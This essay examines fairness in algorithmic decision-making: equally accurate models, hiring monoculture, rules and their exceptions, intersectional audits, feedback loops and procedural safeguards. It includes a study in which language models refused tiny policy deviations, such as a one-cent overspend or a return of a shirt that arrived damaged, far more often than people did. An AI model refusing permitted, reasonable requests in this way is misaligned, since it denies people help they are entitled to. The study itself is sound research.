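If several models are equally accurate, a developer can choose the one that discriminates least. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) explains why this matters in American law. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a plaintiff first shows that a lender, landlord or employer gives opportunities to different groups at different rates. The defendant can reply that the disparity is a business necessity, often by arguing that its model is as accurate as possible. The plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that serves the business equally well. When many models are equally accurate, the defendant's argument from accuracy is much weaker. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) notes that a 2025 executive order has put the doctrine under scrutiny,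 so it is uncertain how far regulators will enforce it.

A company can't rely on finding a fair model by luck. Dai and colleagues show that a model picked at random from the equally accurate ones is usually much less fair than the fairest of them, and that the number of models to choose from grows very quickly as the company accepts a greater loss of accuracy. Their mathematics covers every possible way of assigning decisions to people, including many that no ordinary training method would produce, so searches in practice may improve fairness less.

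In the Catalan study, Singh and Castillo searched for formulas that made the error rates of different groups as similar as possible while giving up at most one percentage point of accuracy on the training data. For people released in 2019, the largest gap between groups was about five percentage points, compared with 15 for RisCanvi. But the formulas they started with already had a gap of only about six points. So most of the improvement over RisCanvi came from better data and a better model rather than from the search.

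*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) recommends that organisations with small budgets compare different families of model before fine-tuning one. It uses 2021 American mortgage data to show how a lender might do this. It also reports that an earlier project changed how mortgage models learned and reduced racial disparities in loan approvals by 13 percent without making the models less accurate.

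A search changes who gets loans as well as how many each group gets. If the lender in the example moves from Model 1 to Model 2 to reduce a disparity, Farah loses her loan and Eli gains one. But the lender can now give a reason for its choice of model, which it could not do when it picked one at random.

### Whether an arbitrary decision wrongs anyone

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that an arbitrary refusal usually isn't unfair, at least when a private employer or lender makes an isolated decision. They consider several things a rejected applicant might mean by "arbitrary".

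An applicant who calls a decision arbitrary may mean that it was unpredictable. People have an interest in being able to plan, but Creel and Hellman doubt that they have a general right to a predictable employer. An applicant who relied on the criteria in a job advertisement may have a claim, but it comes from the advertisement, not from any right against arbitrariness. The complaint may instead be that no rule constrained the decision, which is seldom true of a program.

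The most plausible complaint is that the decision was unreasonable, which Creel and Hellman take to mean that it didn't serve the decision maker's own aims. For example, a lender that wants profit acts unreasonably if its program is bad at identifying people who will repay. That is foolish, but it is hard to say which of an applicant's rights it violates. If the program generally works well and is wrong only about one applicant, the lender hasn't acted unreasonably in this sense, because using the program still serves the lender's aims. On this view, a manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces makes a silly choice but wrongs nobody, as long as other employers choose differently.

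Creel and Hellman limit their argument in ways that matter for many automated systems. They apply it only to fields without set criteria for decisions, and accept that other rights can make arbitrariness wrong, as in criminal justice. A defendant whose freedom depends on which of 78 formulas a prison service adopted may have grounds for complaint that a job applicant does not have. The same is presumably true of someone who meets the legal conditions for a benefit but loses it because of her phrasing.

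Creel and Hellman worry about the scale of arbitrary decisions. When a thousand managers each have their own quirks, an applicant whom one rejects for a bad reason can try the next. If a single program replaces them all, she faces the same quirks wherever she applies. She may lose access to a whole field of work, and an exclusion that large needs a justification, which is missing if the program rejects her for no good reason. Equal error rates or calibration wouldn't protect her, because a program can satisfy either while misjudging the same individuals every time.

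### One system used everywhere

Many employers buy from the same few vendors. According to Bommasani and colleagues, more than 60 percent of the 100 largest American companies were using software from one vendor, HireVue, by May 2023. As a result, the same people could be turned down everywhere. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls this outcome homogenisation and proposes that it will increase when systems share components.

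Bommasani and colleagues tested this on 4.2 million applications submitted to 156 employers through another vendor, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. Applicants play a set of online games. For each job, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees play from how random players do, and the model then either recommends an applicant or doesn't. For an average position, the models recommended 58 percent of applicants.

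Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 percent were not recommended for any of them. If every rejection were independent and had the average probability of 42 percent, only about 3 percent would have been rejected for all four. This rough figure ignores differences between positions, but there were also more people rejected for every position than chance would produce in a more careful comparison that used each position's own rejection rate. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent were rejected for all ten.

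The researchers had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants with all 495 suitable models. Every applicant passed at least 52, so none was excluded entirely. But people don't apply for every job, and in a more realistic simulation they had to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below one in a thousand. If the decisions had been independent, ten applications would have been enough.

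Part of this pattern may be legitimate, since someone who lacks a skill that most jobs need will do badly with any competent screener. Bommasani and colleagues contrast their results with an experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large firms, and rejections at different firms were close to independent. But those researchers had designed the applications to be about equally attractive, so one would expect little correlation whatever software the firms used. A clearer concern is that pymetrics stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for 330 days, so someone who plays badly one afternoon carries that result into every application during that time.

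Combining a vendor's results across positions can also hide disparities between groups. Overall, the models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But when each position was examined separately, about one in ten failed the rule for Black applicants, and those positions received a quarter of Black applicants' applications.

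### Whether more people lose out

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that a shared program does not leave more people without work. If the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people who miss out. Someone ranked second on a list that every firm uses can still get a job, because the first firm hires the top person and the next firm hires the second.

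In their example, three candidates compete for jobs at two firms, each of which hires one person. If the firms share a ranking, the candidate ranked last gets no job. There are six possible rankings, and any given candidate is last in two of them, so the risk of getting no job is one third. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 combinations, and any given candidate gets no job in 12 of them, which is also one third.

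Hedden and Raghavan make a similar point about groups. If every available program were extremely prejudiced against one group or another, using the same program everywhere would shut out some group, while using a mixture of programs might leave openings for every group. If no program had such a prejudice, a shared program could not shut out a whole group, but a mixture still could by accident. They add that discrimination may be easier to find when it comes from a single ranking.

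This answers the charge that a shared program increases the number of people excluded, but it is a weaker answer to a good candidate whom the program misjudges. A model from Hedden and Raghavan's own discussion of accuracy helps to explain why. In it, each firm's program measures a candidate's true quality with some random error. If the errors are independent and there are enough firms, almost all the jobs go to the best candidates, because when one program underrates a good candidate, another will rate them highly. If the firms share a single program, it makes the same mistake at every firm. The same number of people go without jobs, but more of them are good candidates whom the program underrated.

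Hedden and Raghavan suggest combining the different programs into one shared ensemble, which would do at least as well as the mixture. They are unsure whether this is practical, because competing firms would have to pool their programs.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to adjust the program's settings. Language models have a setting called temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. Priest ran GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0, the least random setting, and it gave the same answer in 97.2 percent of cases when it decided identical complaints again. But users of the GPT-6 models in the hiring audit couldn't change the temperature while reasoning was switched on. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) point out in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* that even a model that always gives the same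 answer to the same question may answer differently when the question is reworded.

Fixing the settings also doesn't resolve the choice between equally accurate models. Eli would get the same refusal every time he applied, for no better reason than before. If Creel and Hellman are right, fixing the settings could even make things worse, because a mistake that used to happen only some of the time would happen every time.

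Averaging works better, though not for the hardest cases. A majority vote among 100 models is convincing when they split 90 to 10, but when they split 51 to 49, the result still depends on which 100 models the developer trained. In Priest's study, a majority vote over three standard styles reduced disagreement about money only slightly, from 4.1 to 3.6 percent of pairs for GPT-4o-mini and from 2.3 to 1.9 percent for JEV.

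*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* proposes letting a program decline to decide when its models disagree too much. With a minimum self-consistency (a measure of the models' agreement) of 0.75, random forests trained on the COMPAS data would decline almost half of the cases. Predictions in the declined cases tend to be unreliable. In the census data, the error rate was close to 40 percent among the cases the program declined and 8 percent among the rest. Someone else must then decide the declined cases, and human decisions can be inconsistent too.

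When the formulas disagree about an inmate, Singh and Castillo use the lowest risk score any of them produces, citing the legal principle that doubt should benefit the defendant. Compared with formulas built without the fairness search, this policy reduced the false positive rate from 43 to 28 percent but raised the false negative rate from 17 to 31 percent. It did well on overall accuracy partly because most released inmates do not return to prison. An employer would find this policy harder to apply, because giving one applicant the benefit of the doubt may deny another an interview.

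Language models can also be trained to be more consistent. Prabhune and colleagues rewarded a small model for giving equally informative answers to differently worded versions of a question, including versions that changed only the user's gender. After training, its job and investment recommendations varied less. The reward used entropy, a measure of how much information an answer contains. Two answers can contain the same amount of information but recommend different jobs, so entropy is only a partial check on whether people get the same advice. The training also doesn't teach the model which answer is right.

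Creel and Hellman would rather make the decisions less uniform by adding some randomness, so that a person whom the program misjudges is not shut out everywhere. The philosopher John Broome holds that people with equal claims to something indivisible should have equal chances of getting it, and that people with somewhat weaker claims should have smaller chances. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness requires randomness here, because job candidates are seldom equally deserving and the strongest may have a right to the job. Even if fairness called for chances of 90 and 10 percent, they add, giving the job to the stronger candidate would come closer to those chances than tossing a coin would.

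Their reply is weaker near the cut-off, where equally accurate models disagree and the evidence can't establish which candidates are stronger. A lottery among those candidates would not pass over anyone known to be better. It would also differ from the noise in the hiring audit, because the employer can set the odds, publish them and draw only once. GPT-6 Luna's reruns also gave candidates near the cut-off a chance, but nobody had set the odds, and a recruiter who disliked the shortlist could run the program again.

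## Situations that rules and categories do not fit

A program that always gives the same answer to the same case can still be wrong about an unusual case every time. The electronic form with no place to record an amputation, for example, would have misdescribed every amputee who needed a caregiver. Lawmakers, like program designers, have to decide in advance which facts will matter, a difficulty philosophers have discussed since antiquity.

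### Rules and their exceptions

In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle explains why a good law sometimes gives a bad result. Laws have to be general, but about some matters no general statement is correct in every case. A lawmaker therefore writes down what is right in most cases, knowing that it will sometimes be wrong. When such a case comes up, Aristotle says, the judge should decide as the lawmaker would have if he had known about it. He calls this correction equity and compares it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to the shape of the stone.

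Hart's chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, also in *The Concept of Law*, explains why longer laws would not remove the need for such corrections. We could settle every case in advance only if the world had a limited number of features and we knew every way they could combine. We don't know this, so we don't fully know our own aims either. A town that bans vehicles from its park is thinking of cars and buses, and has decided that quiet matters more than letting them in. It hasn't decided whether quiet matters more than a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, because nobody thought of toy cars. Whoever applies the rule to a toy car has to make that choice. Guidelines for interpreting the word "vehicle" help only up to a point, since they contain general words too. Hart calls this uncertainty at the edges of a rule its open texture.

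*A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) revisits the 1958 debate in which the legal philosopher Lon Fuller answered Hart with a harder case about a rule banning vehicles from a park. In Fuller's case, some residents want to put a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the town meant to keep it out. So even a program that could resolve every ambiguous word in a rule would still have to recognise when to depart from the rule's clear wording.

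Hart didn't think every area of life needs so much discretion. A rule against killing works well because very few circumstances, such as self-defence, change our view of a killing, and we can describe most of them briefly. Where circumstances vary more, lawmakers often use a broad standard such as "reasonable care" and let courts work out what it requires. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) describes such terms as especially hard for language models, because nobody can break them down into well-defined factors and no reference work explains them for every context.

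### Whether moral judgment can be written down

Some philosophers, known as particularists, doubt that morality consists of rules at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* sets out their main argument, that a fact can be a reason for an action in one case and against it in another. The fact that an act is illegal usually counts against it, but may count in favour of it for someone protesting against the law. Similarly, a two-year gap in a CV might count against one applicant, make no difference for another who was ill, and help a third who spent the time nursing a parent and now wants to work in a care home. If so, no fixed weight for gaps would be right for every applicant.

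The philosopher John McDowell argued in 1979 that anyone who applied a set of rules mechanically would sooner or later reach an answer that seemed wrong, however subtle the rules were. If he was right, a designer could not solve the problem by adding conditions to a rule.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser used this view in 2015 to argue against autonomous weapons. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a blog post, sets out their argument in three steps:

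1. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if people can codify it, that is, reduce it to a complete list of principles.
2. Nobody can codify moral judgment.
3. Therefore, machines cannot exercise moral judgment.

None of these steps depends on weapons, so the argument would also apply to a program that decides on welfare benefits.

The second step is disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), the claim that reasons vary means only that they can vary, and some may in fact count the same way in every case. A principle can also be a useful guide even if applying it takes judgment.

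The first step looks weaker now than it did in 2015. Rotterdam's officials never wrote down what makes a welfare recipient suspicious, because the training program derived it from old files. Language models also learn from huge numbers of examples. Philosophical Disquisitions objected to Purves and colleagues at the time that a machine might infer its own principles from cases in this way.

A defender could reply that a trained model is a very long formula, and that McDowell's point applies to formulas of any length. But most philosophers on both sides accept that two cases can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other respect. If so, each complete set of facts has a correct verdict, and in theory one could list them all. Both sides agree that such a list would be too long and shapeless to count as a moral principle, but a model could approximate it without anybody stating a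 principle. Dancy, the best-known particularist, has suggested that neural networks can help explain how people might classify situations without relying on principles.

A different problem arises when a program learns from past decisions, because it may pick up the wrong feature. Hart imagines a father who takes off his hat as he enters a church and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The boy has to work out whether it matters which hand his father used, how quickly he moved, or where he put the hat. He usually gets it right because he already knows what adults care about in church. Rotterdam's program picked up the wrong feature if it learned whom investigators had suspected instead of who had broken the rules. Researchers can test whether language models have learned enough about human concerns from text to avoid such mistakes.

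Purves and colleagues also argue that a machine would not act for the right reasons even if it made the right decisions. Philosophical Disquisitions describes a hypothetical soldier with sound moral judgment who picks a wrong target 20 percent of the time and a machine with no moral judgment that does so 5 percent of the time. In reply, Purves and colleagues appeal to just war theory, which requires soldiers to act on the right intentions. The argument is weaker against a program in a benefits office, where the claimant mainly needs a correct decision.

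### Language models on hard cases

In the case of Fuller's truck, following the words of the rule conflicts with following its purpose. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tested people and language models on cases like this. In one, a restaurant bans dogs to keep out unruly pets. A blind customer with a well-trained guide dog breaks the words of the rule but not its purpose, while a customer with a squawking parrot does the reverse. In the first experiment, 115 people and four models rated how much they agreed that the person described had broken the rule.

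The wording and the purpose influenced the people and all four models. Some cases were new, written after the models' training ended, so the models can't have been repeating published answers to those. People unexpectedly gave the wording slightly less weight in the new cases than in the old ones, and so did every model.

But the models' answers varied less than people's. When different people judged the same case, the standard deviation of their answers averaged 1.16. Across repeated runs, it averaged 0.59 for Claude 3 and 0.57 for GPT-4o, even though the researchers had adjusted each model's temperature to match the human variation as closely as possible. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a similar finding, that models had almost fixed preferences in moral dilemmas while people's were more graded. An agency that used one model would therefore decide borderline cases more uniformly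 than a group of officials, but claimants might never learn that reasonable people disagree about cases like theirs.

Models were much less flexible when they had to act on a rule. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) gave 13 models and 303 Americans ten scenarios, each with six versions of a request that broke a policy. When a family's income was one dollar over the limit for welfare, 79 percent of people approved the benefits. When a friend had said to spend no more than $10 on flour for a birthday cake and the flour cost $10.01, 92 percent bought it. People also considered the size of the violation. Ninety-one percent refused a delivery 15 miles outside a restaurant's delivery area, but 60 percent allowed one 0.01 miles outside. The models tended to refuse however small the violation was. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60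 versions, and Google's Gemini models, the most flexible, did so in 48.

Asking for moral reasoning hardly helped. When told to judge the flour purchase by its consequences, GPT-4o refused to spend the extra cent because the friend might be upset. Training on people's answers worked better. GPT-4o's refusal rates initially differed from people's by an average of 43 percentage points. The gap fell to 29 points after training on yes-or-no answers alone, and to 16 after training on only 50 answers with explanations. Versions trained on one scenario also answered more like people on the others. Explanations may not be essential, though, because Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap fell from 37 points to 16 with yes-or-no answers alone and only to 22 with explanations.

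Decisions closer to the public's are not necessarily fairer. An official may have no legal power to pay a family that is one dollar over the limit, and the next family may be two dollars over. If the official approves every small excess, the real limit becomes higher and harder to predict. By Aristotle's test, a lawmaker who set an income limit probably wanted a limit. The models' rigidity is harder to defend in another scenario, in which a company takes back shirts only in their original condition and a customer's shirt arrived torn. Most people accepted the return, since the company presumably wrote the policy to deal with damage by customers, but the models usually refused it. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

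Models can also make exceptions too readily. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested whether models could judge conversations against written policies, some of which had exceptions. A common mistake was to apply an exception because one phrase resembled its condition, even though the rest of the conversation showed that the condition wasn't met. A benefits program with this fault might excuse a late appeal on medical grounds because the letter mentioned a hospital, even if the letter mentioned it only as the writer's workplace.

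A decision-maker has to notice the facts that justify an exception before making one. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, asked six language models and members of the public to pick out the morally important facts in short stories, weigh them and reach a conclusion. Other people then compared the answers in pairs. On stories from earlier research, no model did worse than the public on any measure, and four did better at picking out the important facts.

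The researchers then wrote 12 new stories that avoided morally loaded words and mixed the important facts with irrelevant ones. Three of the six models now did worse than the public at finding the important facts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated chance of winning a comparison with a member of the public fell from about 53 to 41 percent. Real case files are more like the new stories, so tests with tidy examples probably overstate how well models would do at work. But the judges were not experts, and they rated professional philosophers no higher than the public. Either philosophers are no better at this task or the judges couldn't tell that they were.

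### Checking flexible decisions

A flexible program is harder to check than a rigid one. Programmers can sometimes prove that their software correctly applies a rule about a filing deadline or a tax calculation. For rules that contain a word like "reasonable", *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes verifying only the structure of the argument. Software could confirm that a ruling addresses every required factor in the right order and that each step follows from the one before, but not that a three-week delay was reasonable.

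Officials can also compare a program's answers with people's, but this works least well for hard cases, where it would be most useful, because people disagree about them. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports that leading models agree to some extent with people about what the words of a legal rule cover, but still give some implausible answers to yes-or-no questions. A test also cannot include exceptions that nobody has thought of yet.

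Being able to consider facts that no form asks for has another drawback. A language model that reads a whole letter can notice that a dog is a guide dog, but the writer's tone and vocabulary can also influence its decision. In Priest's study of complaints, rewording the same facts changed some decisions. A fixed form prevents that influence, but it also leaves out the fact that the dog is a guide dog if it has no box for it.

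### People who belong to several groups

Auditors need categories too, and their results depend on which ones they use. Suppose a lender receives 400 applications and approves these numbers:

| | Under 40 | 40 and over | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| Women | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Approval rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A lender can satisfy demographic parity by sex and by age yet refuse every younger woman and every older man. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to favour one party.

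The obvious remedy is to check every combination, but the combinations multiply quickly. If an auditor records two sexes, four age bands, five ethnic groups, whether a person has a disability, and three income bands, there are 2 × 4 × 5 × 2 × 3 = 240 groups. With 10,000 cases, that leaves about 42 people per group. If a program is wrong about 10 percent of them, the usual 95 percent margin of error is

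1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9/42) ≈ 0.09,

or about 9 percentage points either way. The true error rate could be 1 percent or 19 percent. To narrow the margin to 2 points, the auditor would need about 860 people per group and more than 200,000 in all, even if they were spread evenly. In practice, some groups would contain only two or three people. And with 240 groups to examine, around a dozen would look unusual by chance even if the program treated them all alike.

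Kearns and colleagues deal with small groups by weighting each gap by the size of the group. A program satisfies their version of demographic parity, called subgroup fairness, if for every group g in a large collection

(share of people in g) × |approval rate in g − overall approval rate| ≤ γ,

where γ is a small number that the auditor chooses. In the lender's case, younger women are a quarter of applicants and their approval rate is 50 points below the overall rate, so the product is 0.125. An auditor who had set γ at 0.01 would find a clear violation.

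Weighting by group size makes the standard achievable with limited data, but it protects small groups less. If a program refused everyone in a group that made up 1 percent of applicants while approving half of applicants overall, the group's share multiplied by the gap in approval rates would be only 0.005, and the program would pass.

To build a program that meets the standard, Kearns and colleagues set up a contest between two algorithms. One proposes a way of making decisions, and the other searches for the group with the largest weighted gap. The first then adjusts its decisions to reduce that gap, and the process repeats. The researchers proved that the search can be extremely slow, so in practice they use shortcuts that usually find the worst-treated group but are not guaranteed to.

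*Multicalibration* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2018) applies a similar idea to risk scores. A score is multicalibrated if it is approximately calibrated within every group in a large collection, including overlapping groups. The COMPAS score was roughly calibrated by race but not by sex. Multicalibration could require it to be calibrated by both, and for Black women as well.

The method corrects one error at a time. An algorithm looks for a group in which some score is wrong on average. If women under 30 with a score of 0.3 turn out to have the outcome 40 percent of the time, it raises their scores to 0.4 and searches again. The process can't go on for ever, because each correction reduces the mean squared error by

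(share of people whose scores change) × (size of the change)².

If everyone starts with a score of 0.5, the mean squared error is 0.25. If each correction changes the scores of at least 1 percent of people by at least 0.05, it makes the scores more accurate by reducing that error by at least 0.01 × 0.05² = 0.000025, so there can be at most 10,000 corrections.

Like ordinary calibration, multicalibration doesn't equalise error rates or correct for skewed records. The algorithm also needs enough people in each group to distinguish a real error from chance, so it can do little to improve predictions for a group of 42 people.

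Language models may treat people with a particular combination of identities in ways that checking only one attribute would miss. In *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026) gave six models multiple-choice questions about people who differed in race and gender, or in race and social class. In one question, security staff at a shop are talking to Jesus Vazquez, a taxi driver, and Gary Walsh, a dentist. The model is asked who was not involved in theft, and it should answer that it can't tell. In another version, the police arrest Walsh and let Vazquez go, so the right answer is Vazquez.

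The models generally did well when the right answer was that nobody could tell. When the text did give an answer, their accuracy depended on whether that answer fitted a stereotype. The models were more accurate on questions about race and class when the answer fitted the stereotype, but five of the six were more accurate on questions about race and gender when it contradicted the stereotype. An auditor who averaged the two sets of questions could miss both effects. The models also changed some answers when asked again, and none was consistently both fair and reliable. However, a model's mistakes on these quiz questions about strangers may not predict how it would judge a loan application.

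### Several aims in one target

A predictive program needs a single target, although the organisation using it usually has several aims. The program that chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs shows how much the choice of target can matter. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, using the records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at an American hospital. The hospital automatically considered patients with scores in the top 3 percent for extra attention from nurses and doctors.

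At that cut-off, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The program predicted costs about equally well for both races, so an auditor who checked only its cost predictions would have found little wrong. But the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Poorer access to care probably explains part of this difference, and low trust in doctors may explain some of the rest.

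The researchers estimated the effect of correcting the fault in several ways:

| Correction | What they measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give places to sicker Black patients ahead of healthier white patients | Black share of those above the cut-off | 17.7% | 46.5% |
| Train a new model to predict chronic conditions instead of cost | Black share of the top 3 percent | 14.1% | 26.7% |
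| Have the developer predict health and cost together | Extra chronic conditions among Black patients with the same scores as white patients | 48,772 | 7,758 |

The first row is a calculation of what would happen if equally ill patients had the same chance of a place. The second row starts from a different figure because it comes from models that the researchers trained themselves. For the third row, the researchers worked with the program's developer on data about 3.7 million patients across the country, and the disparity fell by 84 percent.

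A large part of the unfairness therefore came from one choice, and the developer could undo most of it without new data or a new kind of model. But the number of chronic conditions doesn't measure need exactly either. It includes only diagnosed conditions, so it may still underestimate the needs of people who rarely see a doctor, and it counts mild asthma the same as heart failure. The hospital may also care about preventing emergencies or saving money, and would have to decide how much each aim should count.

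### When conditions change

Even when the target is well chosen, a program's scores can also become less accurate over time. Suppose a lender's scores are calibrated, so 10 percent of borrowers in one town with a score of 0.1 default. The town's main factory closes and the rate doubles, but the program still gives these borrowers a score of 0.1. If most of them belong to one ethnic group, the scores are no longer calibrated between groups. Retraining on new data would help, but outcomes take time to appear. A court that predicts reoffending within two years has to wait two years to check this year's scores.

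Decisions can also distort the data that later decisions depend on. Suppose two districts each have 100 offences a month, and the police record a fifth of the offences in the district they patrol and none in the other. By chance, the records begin with 21 offences in the first district and 20 in the second. If a program always sends the patrol to the district with more recorded crime, after a year the records will show 261 offences in the first district and 20 in the second, and the program's choices will seem to have been right.

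Real police forces also learn about crime from residents, and few would send every patrol to one place. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues studied a more gradual model, in which each district's chance of a patrol depends on its share of recorded crime. Even a slight difference in true crime rates eventually drew almost all patrols to one district. Reports from residents weakened this effect but didn't remove it. To correct it, the researchers propose giving less weight to offences found where patrols were already likely to go.

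Lenders have a similar problem, because they never find out whether the people they refused would have repaid. If a program wrongly refuses a certain kind of applicant, the lender will therefore have no evidence of the mistake. The lender could approve a few refused applicants at random to learn more, but some of them would be unable to repay, so the lender would lose money and those borrowers would be left in debt.

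Because of feedback, a fairness measure can even harm the people it should help. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, consider a case in which repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A loan then raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. A lender might achieve demographic parity by approving people in a disadvantaged group who have a 50 percent chance of repaying. Their scores would fall by an average of 37.5 points, making it harder for them to borrow again. But if the lender had been refusing people with an 80 percent chance of repaying, approving more of them would raise the group's average score. Whether demographic parity helps therefore depends on how many people the lender was wrongly refusing before.

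### What designers leave out

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) trace many such failures to designers separating a decision from its surroundings. One mistake is to study a score without considering how people act on it. Even if a court's risk scores were fair by every measure, judges might follow high scores for some defendants and disregard them for others. Another mistake is to move a system to a new setting without checking whether it suits that setting. A program that ranks patients by expected cost may help an insurer set its budget but be a poor way to decide who gets a nurse.

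They also warn against treating a formula as the whole meaning of fairness, because people disagree about what fairness means, and it depends partly on procedure. Designers may also forget that a new system changes how people behave. For example, caseworkers who know that the software ignores their notes may stop asking the questions that would reveal an unusual case.

Every way of making decisions leaves something out, including the laws Aristotle discussed, so simplification alone can't be an objection to software. A designer has to find out which omissions do harm. Selbst and colleagues add that the best response may not involve technology. If the hospital's care programme helps patients ranked well below the top 3 percent, adding places might help them more than correcting the ranking again.

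## Reasons, appeals and human review

Procedural fairness is fairness in how someone makes a decision rather than in who gains or loses from it, so a correct decision can still be procedurally unfair.

Suppose a city pays housing benefit to people with less than €10,000 in savings. Marta has €14,000. A program stops her payments without notice. When she phones, the clerk can see only that her risk score was above the threshold. It was high because she had moved three times and missed an appointment. Nobody asks about her savings, and she has no way to appeal. The city and the software company each say the other is responsible. Stopping the payments was the correct outcome because Marta wasn't entitled to them, but the city didn't know that and would have treated her the same way if she had saved only €4,000.

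Some people value fair procedure only because it prevents mistakes. On this view, the city took a careless risk that happened to do Marta no harm. Others think the city owed her an answer whether or not its decision was right. The two views would have different implications for a program that never made mistakes. A hearing could not improve its decisions, but Marta would still need to know which rule she had broken, either to comply with it next year or to argue that the savings limit is too low. Real programs make mistakes, so both views support much the same safeguards.

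### What a fair procedure includes

Marta first needs notice, early enough to respond, that the city has made a decision about her and that a program took part in it. The other safeguards are useless to someone who doesn't know there is anything to dispute.

Marta also needs relevant reasons, and an explanation of her score may not supply them. If the city published every variable in its model with its weight, she would know exactly why her score was high. But moving house three times doesn't breach any condition of the benefit. It might justify a closer look at her file, though only her savings could justify stopping the payments.

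According to *What is Legitimate Decision Support?* (2022), the justification for advice to a decision maker must convince the people it is addressed to and come from an active search for as many different counterarguments as possible. The search matters because a good salesman can convince a judge with a bad argument. The paper considers COMPAS illegitimate by this standard because its score rests on hidden assumptions and relevant criticisms go unanswered.

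A chance to be heard lets a person correct false information and add facts missing from the file. When a mistake would be hard to undo, the hearing should come before the decision takes effect. People assessed with the caregiver form did not have this chance, even though an assessor filled it in for them, because it had no place to record an amputation.

An appeal must be able to change the result. A reviewer who sees only the score, or who reruns the formula on the same file, will reach the same answer. A reviewer needs other information, time to read it and the authority to overrule the program.

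A particular official must be responsible for defending each decision and correcting it if it is wrong. In Nevada's unemployment appeals, that official is a referee, who must approve every ruling the language model drafts. How much this protects claimants depends on how critically the referee reads the drafts.

### Being judged by other people's records

A Wisconsin court used a COMPAS score when it sentenced Eric Loomis. He argued on appeal that his sentence should depend on him and not on statistics about other offenders. He also objected that he couldn't examine how the software weighed the facts about him, because its developer treated that as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016, but ruled that a score may not determine a sentence and that judges who receive a score must also receive written warnings. One of the warnings is that COMPAS can identify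 groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.

Loomis's first objection rests on a claim that Viganò and colleagues defend, the claim to be treated as an individual. A defendant didn't choose the people whose records produced his score, and he can't answer for what they did.

The usual reply is that human judges generalise too. A judge who is lenient towards a defendant with a steady job probably believes that people with jobs reoffend less often. If she distrusts a witness who hesitates, she is relying on a belief about how liars behave. Predicting a person's future from any fact about him requires some assumption about people like him, so a court that refused to generalise would have to give up all forecasts, including the judge's own.

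That reply defeats the demand for a forecast based on one person alone, but it doesn't show that a court should be forecasting at all. Punishment is usually for something a person has done, and evidence about other people's later crimes has no obvious bearing on how much that person deserves.

Another objection to the reply is that a person can answer a judge's generalisation but not a fixed formula's. Suppose a defendant has missed three court dates, and a judge infers that he is likely to miss the next. If he explains that he was in hospital, she can drop the inference, whereas a formula that counts missed dates will count all three whatever he says. The demand for individual treatment is therefore most defensible as a demand to be heard. The objection is weaker against a language model that reads the defendant's letter, because it can take the hospital stay into account.

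### The case against predictive optimization

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) challenge predictive optimization, their term for using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. COMPAS is an example, as are programs that choose which families to investigate for child maltreatment. Software that only checks whether an applicant's income is below a limit does not count, because it makes no prediction.

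The researchers reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 uses of predictive optimization and examined eight influential ones. Developers typically promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency. Wang and colleagues identify seven flaws that undermine these promises, and conclude that any such system is illegitimate by default unless its developer can show how it avoids them. Better prediction would remove some of the flaws but leave most of them in place:

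| Flaw | Example | Would better prediction remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| People's futures are hard to predict | A hospital program for detecting sepsis | Yes |
| The program meets people unlike those it learned from | A pre-trial risk tool used across the United States | Yes, if it predicts well where courts use it |
| It performs worse for some groups | Programs that select families for investigation | In part |
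| The target differs from the goal | Health costs as a stand-in for need | No |
| A good prediction may lead to a bad decision | Higher bail | No |
| People can't contest the result | Dutch welfare fraud detection | No |
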